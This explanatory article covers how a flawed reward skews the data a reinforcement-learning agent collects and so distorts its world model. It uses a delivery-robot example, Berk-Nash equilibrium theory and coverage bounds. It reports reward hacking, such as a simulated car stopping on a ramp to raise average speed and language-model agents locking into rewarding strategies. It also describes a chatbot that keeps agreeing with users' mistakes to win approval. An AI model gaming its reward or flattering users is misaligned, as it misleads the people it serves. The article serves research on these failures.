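# How a flawed reward distorts an agent's world model through the data it gathers

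## How a reward can change what an agent believes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent produces its own training data by acting, whereas a program that learns to sort photographs uses a collection that somebody else assembled. When the agent's behaviour changes, so does the data it learns from. The reward leads the agent to some parts of the environment and away from others, which its designers may not intend, and the agent learns little about the parts it avoids. A badly chosen reward can therefore give the agent a wrong picture of its environment even when all its observations are true.

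### The learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, breaks the process into discrete time steps. The environment provides a state, meaning the situation at that moment, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent selects an action according to its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats:

$$S_t \to A_t \to (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1})$$

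Some agents adjust their policy directly from rewards. Others also build a world model, which is what an agent has learned about how its environment responds to actions. In robotics, this is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the likely next state. A language model acting as an agent may have no separate predictor, in which case its world model consists of the expectations contained in its weights or written notes.

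*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop of current systems with an explicit world model, such as DreamerV3. The agent runs its policy in the real environment and stores the observations, actions and rewards. It fits the world model to this data, uses the model to generate imagined sequences of events, and improves the policy on those sequences. It then returns to the real environment for more data. The policy trains only on imagined experience, so it has no direct protection against errors in the model.

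The fitting step is where behaviour gets into the model. As Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, most methods choose the model $\hat{M}$ that makes the recorded outcomes most probable:

$$\max_{\hat{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \hat{M}(s' \mid s, a) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data, $s$ and $a$ are a state and the action taken in it, and $s'$ is the state that followed. The average is over the stored data, so a situation that makes up 90% of the data gets 90% of the weight, and one the agent never entered gets none.

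An agent's visit distribution (often called the occupancy measure in technical papers) is the share of its experience that it spends in each situation and on each action. Coverage describes how well the gathered data include the situations and actions that a later decision depends on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that coverage concerns the consequences of actions, and that neither the size of a dataset nor its visual variety guarantees it. Coverage also depends on what the agent does next. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) gives the example of a simulated helicopter: a model fitted to flights near the desired path can predict those flights well, yet the controller built from it may steer the helicopter into regions where the model predicts poorly.

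### True and flawed rewards

The true reward is the measure of success that designers want the agent to pursue. They can seldom write it down completely, so they train the agent on a signal that is easier to measure or optimise. Where that signal departs from the true reward, it is a flawed reward, which researchers often call a proxy reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging onto a highway and rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Larger policy networks learned to stop the controlled car on the ramp. Highway traffic then never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute also grew longer because the car on the ramp was stuck.

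Developers often train language models on scores from a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score cannot capture everything people value in an answer, and that training then favours features that happened to win approval, such as an authoritative tone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses a different kind of flaw, in which an agent observes the wrong reward because of a sensor error or a software bug.

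Designers sometimes change the reward on purpose so that the agent gathers different data. They may add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or expected information. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) describes one such method, Plan2Explore, which trains several world models side by side and rewards the agent for reaching places where their predictions disagree. A flawed reward causes problems through the same mechanism, because it also changes what data the agent gathers.

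### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a tiled floor. It slips on 10% of dry tiles and 50% of wet ones. The designers want the parcels to arrive quickly and undamaged, and the true reward is for doing that. But a faulty sensor adds reward for every dry tile the robot crosses. The robot comes to prefer long dry detours, even where a short, careful wet crossing would be better for the delivery. As a result, its log contains many dry crossings and very few wet ones.

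Every entry in that log is correct, because the fault affects the reward and not how slips are recorded. What the robot learns about the floor depends on the kind of model it has.

If the model keeps separate slip rates for dry and wet tiles, it estimates the wet rate from only a few crossings. Two wet crossings without a slip might put that estimate at zero, and it could stay there for a long time because the sensor's bonus keeps the robot on dry ground whatever the model predicts about wet ground. Enough wet crossings would correct the estimate. Using a single slip rate for the whole floor is a worse problem, because no single number fits both kinds of tile. Such a model class is called misspecified, meaning that none of its candidate models matches the real environment everywhere. The best-fitting rate is an average of the dry and wet rates weighted by visits, so a robot that rarely crosses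 wet tiles will settle near the dry rate, even with more data of the same kind (the arithmetic is in the next section).

The error may do no harm at first. But if somebody blocks the dry corridor or an engineer repairs the sensor, the robot will plan a fast route over wet tiles because it expects to slip rarely.

A robot with a working sensor would also favour dry tiles to some extent, because it slips less on them, so it would learn less about wet ones. Every agent that acts on what it has learned leaves similar gaps in its knowledge. A flaw in the reward changes where those gaps are, and nothing about the flaw ensures that they are harmless.

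### Reward hacking, model exploitation and distortion through data

Two better-known failures resemble the robot's false idea of the floor. One is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the flawed reward while doing badly on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. The robot would be reward hacking if it drove in circles on dry tiles all day to collect the bonus instead of delivering parcels. Its behaviour would be wrong, but its model of the floor, including both slip rates, could be perfect.

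The other is model exploitation, which means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will go well. *RENEW* (2026) explains that a policy optimised inside an imperfect model finds the transitions that the model gets wrong, and earns returns there that do not carry over to the real environment. Suppose the robot's model underestimates the risk on the tiles beside the loading bay. A planner that compares hundreds of routes will tend to pick a route across those tiles because of that error. This can happen even with a flawless reward. According to the short history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers used the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" long before "model exploitation" became established in the late 2010s.

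Distortion through data is about where the model's errors come from. The reward influences where the agent goes, which shapes the errors its model contains. A robot whose model rates wet tiles as almost as safe as dry ones has this problem even if no planner has yet acted on that error. The three problems can occur in sequence, with reward hacking skewing the data, the skewed data putting an error in the model, and a planner exploiting the error. They still need different repairs. Correcting the reward stops the robot from circling, but it does not by itself erase what the robot has already learned about the floor.

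In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues usefully assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant went wrong. If missing data leads to an optimistic prediction, a bad plan and then a crash, they class the crash as a data failure. When the designers left a hazard out of the objective, they class it as a failure of the objective, even if the model predicted everything correctly. By the same rule, the robot's failure began with the sensor that kept it off the wet tiles, one stage before those tiles were missing from its data.

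A flawed reward can also distort a world model directly. The world models that Mete and colleagues describe typically include a part that predicts rewards, and if the recorded rewards are wrong, that part learns the wrong rewards. The robot's model would then predict a bonus on dry tiles because its log contained one. The reward can similarly affect models such as MuZero, a game-playing system that learns only what it needs to predict rewards and values and to plan with them, because it helps determine what information they retain. These direct effects matter in practice but need no special explanation. The harder question here is how predictions about the environment itself can go wrong when the records of it are accurate.

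### Three links

For a flawed reward to do harm in this way, three things have to happen:

1. The flawed reward changes the agent's behaviour.
2. The changed data lead to a wrong model.
3. The wrong model leads to bad or lasting decisions.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold, so a study that demonstrates one of them leaves the other two open.

The most familiar evidence is for the link from reward to behaviour, and even there the outcome varies. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards across simulated traffic, epidemic control, blood glucose management and a video game. The true reward fell in five cases. In the video game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also tended to score well on the true reward, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. The agents learned policies without an explicit world model, so the experiments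 cannot show how a flawed reward affects one.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides slightly more relevant evidence. It reports that language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in small text-based worlds, locked into locally rewarding strategies before they had encountered the safe one. The flawed reward thus narrowed the models' experience, but task scores cannot show whether they also formed false expectations about those worlds.

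Skewed data can leave a model intact, as the example of the robot with two slip rates and enough wet crossings shows. Researchers can test the link from data to model by training a model on a dataset they have deliberately skewed. A bad result shows that such data damage the model, but it does not show whether any realistic reward would have produced them. Good predictions on the agent's usual routes are also weak evidence that the model is sound. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that a world model can be exact on everything an agent visits while all the uncertainty lies in actions it has not tried. In the environments constructed for the proof, no number of recorded episodes is enough to determine how much of a performance shortfall is due to the world model.

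A more accurate world model does not always lead to better decisions. A wrong figure for wet tiles, for example, does no harm on a route that has none. Wei and colleagues review findings that a model's accuracy often fails to track the reward its agent earns. Specialists call this problem objective mismatch, because training pushes the model towards accurate prediction and the policy towards high reward, and progress on one can fail to improve the other. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained agents to predict their next observation in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in one condition scored the predictions against a deliberately mismatched target. When the researchers shuffled those scores among the predictions, prediction accuracy rose by 22.33% but task performance fell.

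Whether a bad decision lasts depends on the data it produces. If the robot tries the wet corridor and slips repeatedly, the slips enter its log and can correct the model. But if its error keeps it out of the wet corridor, it never collects the data that would correct the model. In both cases the agent is in a feedback loop, meaning that its outputs shape the data it trains on next.

Few studies follow the whole sequence from a prediction to its consequence, and Wang and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their evidence.

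### One problem under several names

Several fields have encountered parts of this problem separately. Control engineers call it the closed-loop identification problem. In the 1970s, they showed that a controller that always acts on its current best model may learn only how the system behaves under the actions it has settled on. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this happens because the controller stops exploring as its estimates converge.

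Economists use the term self-confirming equilibrium when beliefs stay wrong because people don't experiment, and Berk-Nash equilibrium when none of the models a person considers is the true one. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe a worker who overlooks that she is more likely to lose her job when new ones are hard to find. She becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

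In what psychologists call the hot stove effect, a person who underrates an option rarely tries it again, so the error survives, whereas trying an overrated option tends to expose the error. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias appears even in a learner that only averages what it has observed. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, use at least three terms for a related effect, which *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) lists: feedback loop, algorithmic confounding and closed loop feedback.

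These problems have no single agreed name, and they overlap without being identical. In most work by engineers, economists and psychologists, the reward is accurate, and the learner goes wrong by pursuing it too narrowly or with too simple a model. That work is mainly relevant to how changed data leads to a wrong model. Recommender systems come closer to the full problem because, as Pan and colleagues note, their engineers commonly optimise clicks or watch time instead of users' well-being, which is much harder to measure.

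## When self-chosen data distort a model: the theory

Economists have shown that when an agent learns from data its own actions produce, it settles in the long run on the candidate model with the smallest prediction error. Each situation counts toward that error in proportion to how often the agent visits it. A flawed reward can distort the model by changing how often the agent visits each situation. Whether it does depends mainly on whether any candidate model is true and whether the agent ever visits the situations that matter. The mathematics describes how changed data lead to a wrong model, and it is the same for accurate and flawed rewards.

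### Prediction error weighted by visits

Suppose an agent has a set of candidate models indexed by a parameter $\theta$. Model $\theta$ gives the probability $Q_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The true probability is $Q(s' \mid s,a)$, and the set may not contain a model that matches it.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain how an agent chooses between two candidates, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, if it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After each observation, the agent multiplies its odds on $\theta_1$ by the probability that $\theta_1$ gave to that observation, and divides them by the probability that $\theta_2$ gave. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by a sum of many small terms, and each combination of state and action contributes to the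 sum as often as the agent encounters it. After $t$ observations, for large $t$, the odds are roughly

$$\text{odds}_t \approx \text{odds}_0 \times \exp\{\, t\,[K(m,\theta_2) - K(m,\theta_1)]\,\}$$

Here $m(s,a)$ is the visit distribution and $K$ is what Esponda and Pouzo call the weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$K(m,\theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a) \sum_{s'} Q(s' \mid s,a)\, \ln \frac{Q(s' \mid s,a)}{Q_\theta(s' \mid s,a)}$$

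The inner sum measures how far the candidate's predictions are from the truth for one state and action, and is zero when they are exactly right. The outer sum averages these errors, weighting each by how often the agent visits that state and action. If $\theta_1$ has the smaller average error, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the amount of data. Esponda and Pouzo prove a similar result for a whole range of candidates in environments where actions affect future states: once the visit distribution settles, beliefs concentrate on the candidate or candidates with the smallest $K$.

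The same applies to world models fitted in the usual way, by maximising the probability of the recorded outcomes. With enough data, the average log-probability of those outcomes is a constant minus $K$, so maximising it minimises $K$.

The reward does not appear in $K$, but it affects the weights in $K$ through the agent's policy. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, set out the same theory in the notation of reinforcement learning. The agent chooses the policy that earns the most reward according to its current model. That policy, acting in the real environment, determines how often each state and action occurs, and these frequencies are the weights in $K$. So two different rewards will produce the same model of the environment if they lead the agent to the same states and actions equally often. A small flaw in the reward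 can greatly change the model if it changes where the agent spends its time.

### The wet floor in three versions

Suppose the delivery robot, which slips on 10% of dry tiles and 50% of wet ones, works on a mostly wet floor. With a working sensor, it would take half its steps on dry tiles, but the faulty sensor raises that share to 90%.

**One slip rate for all tiles.** If the robot's model has a single slip rate $\theta$, setting the derivative of $K$ to zero gives the average of the two true rates, weighted by visits:

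$$\theta^* = m_{\text{dry}} \times 0.10 + m_{\text{wet}} \times 0.50$$

The estimate is 0.30 with an even split and $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.14$ with the faulty sensor. Both are wrong for every tile, but 0.14 is close to the true value for dry tiles (0.10) and far too low for wet ones (0.50).

More data of the same kind will not correct the estimate. The random error falls from about 0.01 after 1,000 steps to about 0.001 after 100,000, but the estimate still converges on 0.14. Bayes' rule leads to the same result quickly. If the robot starts by giving 0.14 and 0.30 equal probability, after 100 steps with the faulty sensor the odds are typically about 1,100 to 1 in favour of 0.14. With a working sensor on the same floor, they would be about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 0.30.

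**Separate slip rates, with visits to both kinds of tile.** $K$ splits into a dry part and a wet part, each with its own parameter. The share of wet visits scales the wet part, but as long as that share is above zero, the wet part is still lowest at a slip rate of 0.50. The robot therefore eventually learns both rates correctly, unless early results drive it away from wet tiles, which would introduce a separate bias in small samples.

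The flawed reward still slows learning. In 1,000 steps, the robot makes 100 wet visits with the faulty sensor and 500 with a working one, so the standard error of its wet estimate (the typical random error) is about 0.05 instead of 0.022. With the faulty sensor, it needs 5,000 steps to estimate wet tiles as precisely as it would in 1,000 with a working one.

If the model has separate slip rates for wet and dry tiles but the robot never crosses a wet tile, the wet part drops out of $K$. Every wet slip rate then fits the data equally well, so the robot keeps its initial estimate. If its engineers set that estimate to 0.10, it will still be 0.10 after a million dry crossings. Esponda and Pouzo note that the weighted divergence does not restrict beliefs about untried actions beyond the limits of the model class.

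Neural networks used as world models probably fall between these versions. A large network can represent different slip rates for wet and dry tiles, but it uses many of the same parameters to predict both. When wet tiles are rare in the data, its predictions for them may depend heavily on what it learned from dry ones.

### When the model stays correct

Esponda and Pouzo give two conditions that together protect an agent from this kind of error. First, the agent's model must be correctly specified, meaning that the true transition probabilities are among the candidates. Second, the model must be strongly identified, meaning that all the candidates that best fit the agent's data make the same predictions for every situation and action, including those the agent never encounters or tries. Their Proposition 1 states that when both conditions hold, an agent whose behaviour and beliefs have settled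 acts exactly as if it had known the true environment from the start.

"Correctly" here refers only to the environment. An agent that meets both conditions can still hack a flawed reward.

An agent can achieve strong identification without going everywhere. Suppose the robot's engineers know that wet tiles are exactly five times as slippery as dry ones and build this into the model, so the robot has only one number to learn. It estimates a dry rate of 0.10 from dry crossings and multiplies by five to get the correct wet rate of 0.50, although it has never touched a wet tile. But if the engineers wrongly assume that wet tiles are only twice as slippery, the robot gets a wet rate of 0.20 from the same log. The model is now misspecified, and the robot cannot detect the error from dry crossings alone.

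If the true model is among the candidates but strong identification fails, the agent may or may not settle on the behaviour of a fully informed agent. Its predictions can be wrong only about things it never does, as with the robot that stays off wet tiles.

If none of the candidates is true, the agent can be wrong even about situations it encounters regularly, like the robot with a single slip rate. Its errors then depend on its own behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this can happen even when the agent keeps experimenting. Some exploration would help the robot that has never seen a wet tile, but it would only move the robot with one slip rate to another compromise between the two true rates.

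Beliefs may never settle. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, somebody repeatedly tosses a fair coin but believes that its probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. Both values are equally far from the truth, so beliefs have no single best fit to converge on.

### Beliefs and behaviour that support each other

The robot calculations took the visits as given, but in practice they are part of a feedback loop. Esponda and Pouzo describe where this loop can come to rest. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a combination of behaviour and beliefs that meets three conditions:

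1. The agent's policy earns the most reward, according to its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs include only candidates that minimise $K$, given its visit distribution.
3. That visit distribution is the one its policy produces in the real environment.

The name "Berk-Nash equilibrium" combines Nash equilibrium, from game theory, with the work of R. H. Berk, who studied Bayesian learning with an incorrect model in 1966. The robot with one slip rate and a faulty sensor is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if believing the rate is 0.14 leads it to spend 90% of its steps on dry tiles, and 0.14 is the best available fit to the data it gathers by doing so.

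In a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, the agent can be wrong only about actions it does not take. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium is always self-confirming if the model is correctly specified. To find the error in a self-confirming equilibrium, an engineer would have to collect new observations, because none of the agent's existing ones contradict its beliefs. But the log of the robot that assumes one slip rate for all tiles already contains the evidence, because the slips cluster on wet tiles. The robot cannot use this evidence because its model cannot represent a difference between tiles.

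Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. They also show that if an agent's behaviour and visits settle, they settle on such an equilibrium, at least when the agent cares mostly about immediate reward. For a more patient agent, the proof also requires that the agent expects to learn nothing more. These results do not guarantee that behaviour will settle, and they give no estimate of how long it would take. For an engineer with a limited training budget, the model's errors before behaviour settles could matter more than its error at equilibrium.

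Zhu and Han assume that every policy eventually visits every state, and they add a term that favours random choice. Such an agent keeps trying every action, so it avoids errors that persist only because an action is never tried, but a misspecified model can still cause other errors. He and Libgober (2020) note in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* that most work in this field takes the misspecification as given and studies its consequences. An engineer therefore cannot use the theory to determine whether a particular neural network is flexible enough to escape the problem.

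### An investor who underestimates productivity

A model that leaves out one relevant variable can be enough to cause a lasting error. Esponda and Pouzo describe an investor who decides in each period how much of her income $y$ to consume and how much, $x$, to invest. Her satisfaction from consumption is $z \ln(y-x)$, where $z$ is a shock that can be low or high. Her income in the next period, $y'$, follows

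$$\ln y' = \alpha + \beta \ln x + \gamma z + \xi$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how much investment raises income, and $\xi$ is random noise. If $\gamma$ is positive, productivity is high when the investor most enjoys consuming. She does not know about this connection, so she leaves $\gamma z$ out of her model and treats all variation in productivity as noise.

When $z$ is low, consumption gives her less satisfaction, so she invests a larger share of her income. Productivity is also low in those periods, so she sees disappointing income after investing a large share and concludes that investment is less productive than it is.

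In this model, minimising $K$ amounts to fitting an ordinary linear regression, and her estimate of $\beta$ is

$$\hat{\beta} = \beta + \gamma\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, \ln x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln x)}$$

The covariance is negative because she invests more when $z$ is low, so her estimate of $\beta$ is too small. Esponda and Pouzo show that she invests something in at least one equilibrium, and that in every such equilibrium she underestimates $\beta$ and invests too little. If $\gamma$ were negative, she would overestimate $\beta$.

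In another equilibrium, she believes that $\beta$ is zero, so she invests nothing and never sees evidence to the contrary. Esponda and Pouzo exclude this equilibrium because it would not last if she experimented even occasionally.

The investor is probably the clearest example in this literature of how a reward can create an error in a model. Her reward is accurate, since $z$ does change how much she enjoys consumption. But it also determines when she invests, and the timing is related to the variable her model leaves out. If her enjoyment did not vary, she would invest the same share in every period. The covariance would then be zero and she would estimate $\beta$ correctly, even though her model would still leave out that variable.

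A flawed reward could do similar damage. Suppose a faulty sensor gives the delivery robot extra reward for driving fast in the evening, when the floor happens to be dirty. If the robot's model has no variable for dirt, it will attribute the extra slips caused by dirt to speed.

### A monopolist whose beliefs push back

A feedback loop does not have to make an error grow. Esponda and Pouzo also analyse a company with no competitors that chooses between a low and a high price each period. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the company believes the chance of a sale depends only on the current price.

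The following numbers satisfy their assumptions. The prices are 10 and 14. After a period with a sale, the chance of another is 90% at the low price and 70% at the high one. After a period without a sale, the chances of a sale are 60% and 30%. The company estimates one sales rate for each price, averaged over both kinds of period. The table shows the revenue the company comes to expect if it occasionally tries each price.

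| How often the company charges 14 | Periods that follow a sale | Expected revenue at 10 | Expected revenue at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 86% | 8.57 | 9.00 |
| Half the time | 69% | 8.08 | 8.08 |
| Almost always | 50% | 7.50 | 7.00 |

Charging 14 reduces sales, so more periods come right after a period without a sale. In those periods, 14 does especially badly. The more often the company charges 14, the worse 14 looks compared with 10, so the company moves back towards 10. If it charges 10 almost all the time, 14 starts to look better. It ends up charging each price half the time, the only point where both seem equally good.

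This loop limits itself, but it does not lead the company to the truth. The company would earn an average of 8.57 per period if it always charged 10, but it earns only 8.08. It has no reason to change, because it expects the same revenue from either price.

Without the occasional trials, a company that always charges 10 could believe that nobody would buy at 14, and a company that always charges 14 could believe the same about 10. Both situations would be Berk-Nash equilibria.

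Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the theory to language models and find both kinds of loop in one small example. A chatbot can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and a rater then approves or disapproves of the answer. All the chatbot's candidate models assume that if agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$, correction wins it with probability $1-\theta$. The chatbot therefore cannot represent a rater who likes both. If it agrees in a share $w$ of its answers, and the true approval rates are $p_A$ for agreement and $p_C$ for correction, the best fit is

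$$\theta^* = w\,p_A + (1-w)(1-p_C)$$

Suppose the rater approves of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. A chatbot that always agrees settles on $\theta = 0.6$. It then predicts that corrections will win approval only 40% of the time, so it goes on agreeing, even though corrections would win approval more often. A chatbot that always corrects settles on $\theta = 0.2$ and goes on correcting. Whether a chatbot ends up agreeing or correcting depends on whether it starts above or below 75% agreement.

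With approval rates of 30% and 40%, each behavior instead makes the other look better. Constant agreement leads to $\theta = 0.3$, which favors correction, and constant correction leads to $\theta = 0.6$, which favors agreement, so the chatbot keeps switching between the two.

Xu and colleagues then ran a similar game with six language models, whose prompts included the results of their last ten answers. The models switched most often when both approval rates were low, as the theory predicts. When both were high, their behaviour varied widely between runs. These results are weak evidence that the models held the beliefs described in the theory, because simply repeating an answer after approval and switching after disapproval would also produce the most switching when approval is rare. Unlike the robot, the chatbot is predicting its own reward, which is approval, so the reward affects its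 model directly as well as through its choice of answers.

### Data chosen for information

An agent may still make these errors even if it chooses its data purely to learn as much as possible. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, used simulations to test a method that picks each experiment for the information it should provide about a model's parameters. Active learning bias is the extra prediction error that results when data chosen this way do not represent the situations in which people will use the model.

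For example, suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$. If the candidate models have the form $y = \beta x^2$, data from a small part of the range are enough to find $\beta$, and the model then works everywhere. But if the candidate models are straight lines, $y = \beta x$, data from around $x = 1$ give a slope of about 1. The line predicts about 10 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 100.

In their main experiment, Sloman and colleagues generated data from quadratic curves and fitted straight lines, quadratic curves and cubic curves to the data. They compared the information-seeking method with random sampling over 100 observations, and repeated each comparison 1,000 times. With quadratic and cubic models, which can both represent the true curves, the information-seeking method reached the lowest possible error faster than random sampling. With straight lines, it ended with a higher error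 than random sampling.

The bias was larger when the true curve was further from a straight line, even though the method sampled in the same way for every curve. In a linear regression, its choices depend on the form of the model, the prior and the assumed noise, but not on the results it observes. In terms of $K$, the weights stayed the same and the errors they applied to grew.

Sloman and colleagues almost eliminated the bias by raising the standard deviation of the noise assumed in the model from 100 to 1,000. The improvement remained when they kept the original choice of experiments, so it came from the model's less confident predictions. However, assuming more noise weakens the conclusions that the same amount of data can support.

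They found a similar pattern in a more realistic simulation, in which a program learned people's preferences from their choices between 200 gambles. The simulated people followed prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, but the program assumed they followed classical expected utility theory. The information-seeking method again did worse than random sampling, although the size of the bias was less strongly related to the degree of misspecification.

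These results matter for exploration bonuses because some bonuses reward an agent for expected information in much the same way. Such a bonus can help an agent that has never visited wet tiles, but it does not guarantee a good model if none of the candidate models is true. The simulations used much simpler models than a robot's neural network, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how large it would be in practice.

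### How much worse the errors can get

A misspecified model can look accurate on the agent's own data and do much worse elsewhere. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that ordinary least squares regression can multiply the error due to misspecification by the density ratio, which is how much more common a situation is in later use than it was in training. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids this multiplication. Reweighting the data is another possible remedy.

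When the robot's model uses a single slip rate of 0.14, its average squared error on the usual routes is 0.0144. If the routes change so that half the tiles are wet, wet tiles become five times as common as they were in the training data. The error rises to 0.0656, 4.6 times as high, although the model has not changed.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides this kind of error into three parts. The first is the error that even the best candidate would make in the new situations. For the robot, the best single rate on half-wet routes is 0.30, which has an error of 0.04. The gap between the learned rate and that best rate adds 0.0256, and these two parts account for the full error of 0.0656.

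The third part depends on whether the two errors point in the same direction. It is zero for the robot, but in more complex models it can be positive or negative. If it is negative, the errors partly cancel and the skewed data do less harm than one would expect. Even then, the data cannot produce a better model than the best candidate for the new situations. An agent also has no reason to expect the errors to cancel, because the direction of its model's errors has no necessary connection with where its reward leads it.

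## When a distorted model leads to bad decisions: the theory

An agent with limited memory can do well by learning little about places it has no reason to visit. But errors about those places can reverse its ranking of the available options. For an agent with a flawed reward, which of these applies depends largely on whether its reward or behaviour later changes.

### What an agent can afford to ignore

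Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest case for leaving parts of the environment out of a model. They start from how planners use one. Many planners estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. They begin with rough values $v$ and improve them by repeating a step called a Bellman update:

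$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the model supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will reach the same result with either model, however much their other predictions differ.

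This lets a small model serve as well as a large one. Grimm and colleagues prove that the usual fitting method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is among the candidates. They then compared the two approaches on small tasks, such as moving through a grid of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially among the models with the least capacity. However, all the data came from random actions, so the results do not show how either approach handles data skewed by an agent's own behaviour.

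Fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect model does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement so that the model only has to give the correct value for each policy. Many models can meet this condition, and all of them lead to an optimal policy even if they get irrelevant details wrong, such as the background of an image. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this general approach "task-relevant misspecification", because the model is correct about values but may be wrong about observations.

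The guarantee holds only if the model is right about every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. If the model's training leaves out just one such policy, and it is the only optimal one, the planner may miss it.

### A model that suits the wrong reward

Values depend on the reward, so a model that gives the right values under a flawed reward may have saved capacity by leaving out details that matter under the intended reward.

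Suppose the designers of the delivery robot forgot to penalise damaged parcels, and a slip causes damage but no delay. The robot then expects the same future reward, say 10, whether or not it slips. The slip rate cancels out of the Bellman update, so a model with a 10% slip rate on wet tiles is as good for planning as one with the true rate of 50%. Now suppose the designers add the penalty, and the value after a slip falls to 4. Leaving aside discounting and immediate rewards, a step onto a wet tile is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$. The model with the 10% rate gives 9.4, so the error that had no effect on planning under the old reward now makes the robot overestimate the value of the step by 2.4.

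The reward also influences which policies the model can evaluate accurately, because the agent gathers data only from policies it has run. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this in the game-playing system MuZero, training 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately over very short horizons, but their errors grew over longer ones, even for the agent's own behaviour. Errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the pole and landing tasks, early models were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later.

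The researchers then let a planner search these models freely, without steering it towards the agent's usual actions. The search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than a search with the true model. MuZero normally steers its search towards those actions, which keeps it where the model is more accurate. The experiments show how much a model's accuracy can depend on the behaviour that produced its data. Because the rewards in these tasks were accurate, the experiments did not test how a flawed reward would change the results.

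### The coverage ratio

Ross and Bagnell work out how much this dependence can cost. They measure a policy $\pi$ by its expected total cost $J(\pi)$, so lower is better. The coverage ratio is the policy's largest density ratio, meaning the share of time it spends in a situation, $m_\pi(s,a)$, divided by that situation's share of the training data, $\nu(s,a)$:

$$c_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{m_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

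If a policy puts the robot on wet tiles 80% of the time and wet tiles make up 10% of the data, the ratio is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. If wet tiles make up half the data, the ratio is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$.

Suppose the agent fits a model to the data and finds the best policy $\hat{\pi}$ according to that model. Ross and Bagnell prove that, for any other policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi') + \frac{c_{\hat{\pi}} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon$$

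Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error on the training data. The factor $H = \gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$ converts prediction error into cost, where $C$ is the range of possible costs per step. If the planner finds only an approximately optimal policy, the bound has an extra term for how far that policy falls short of optimal.

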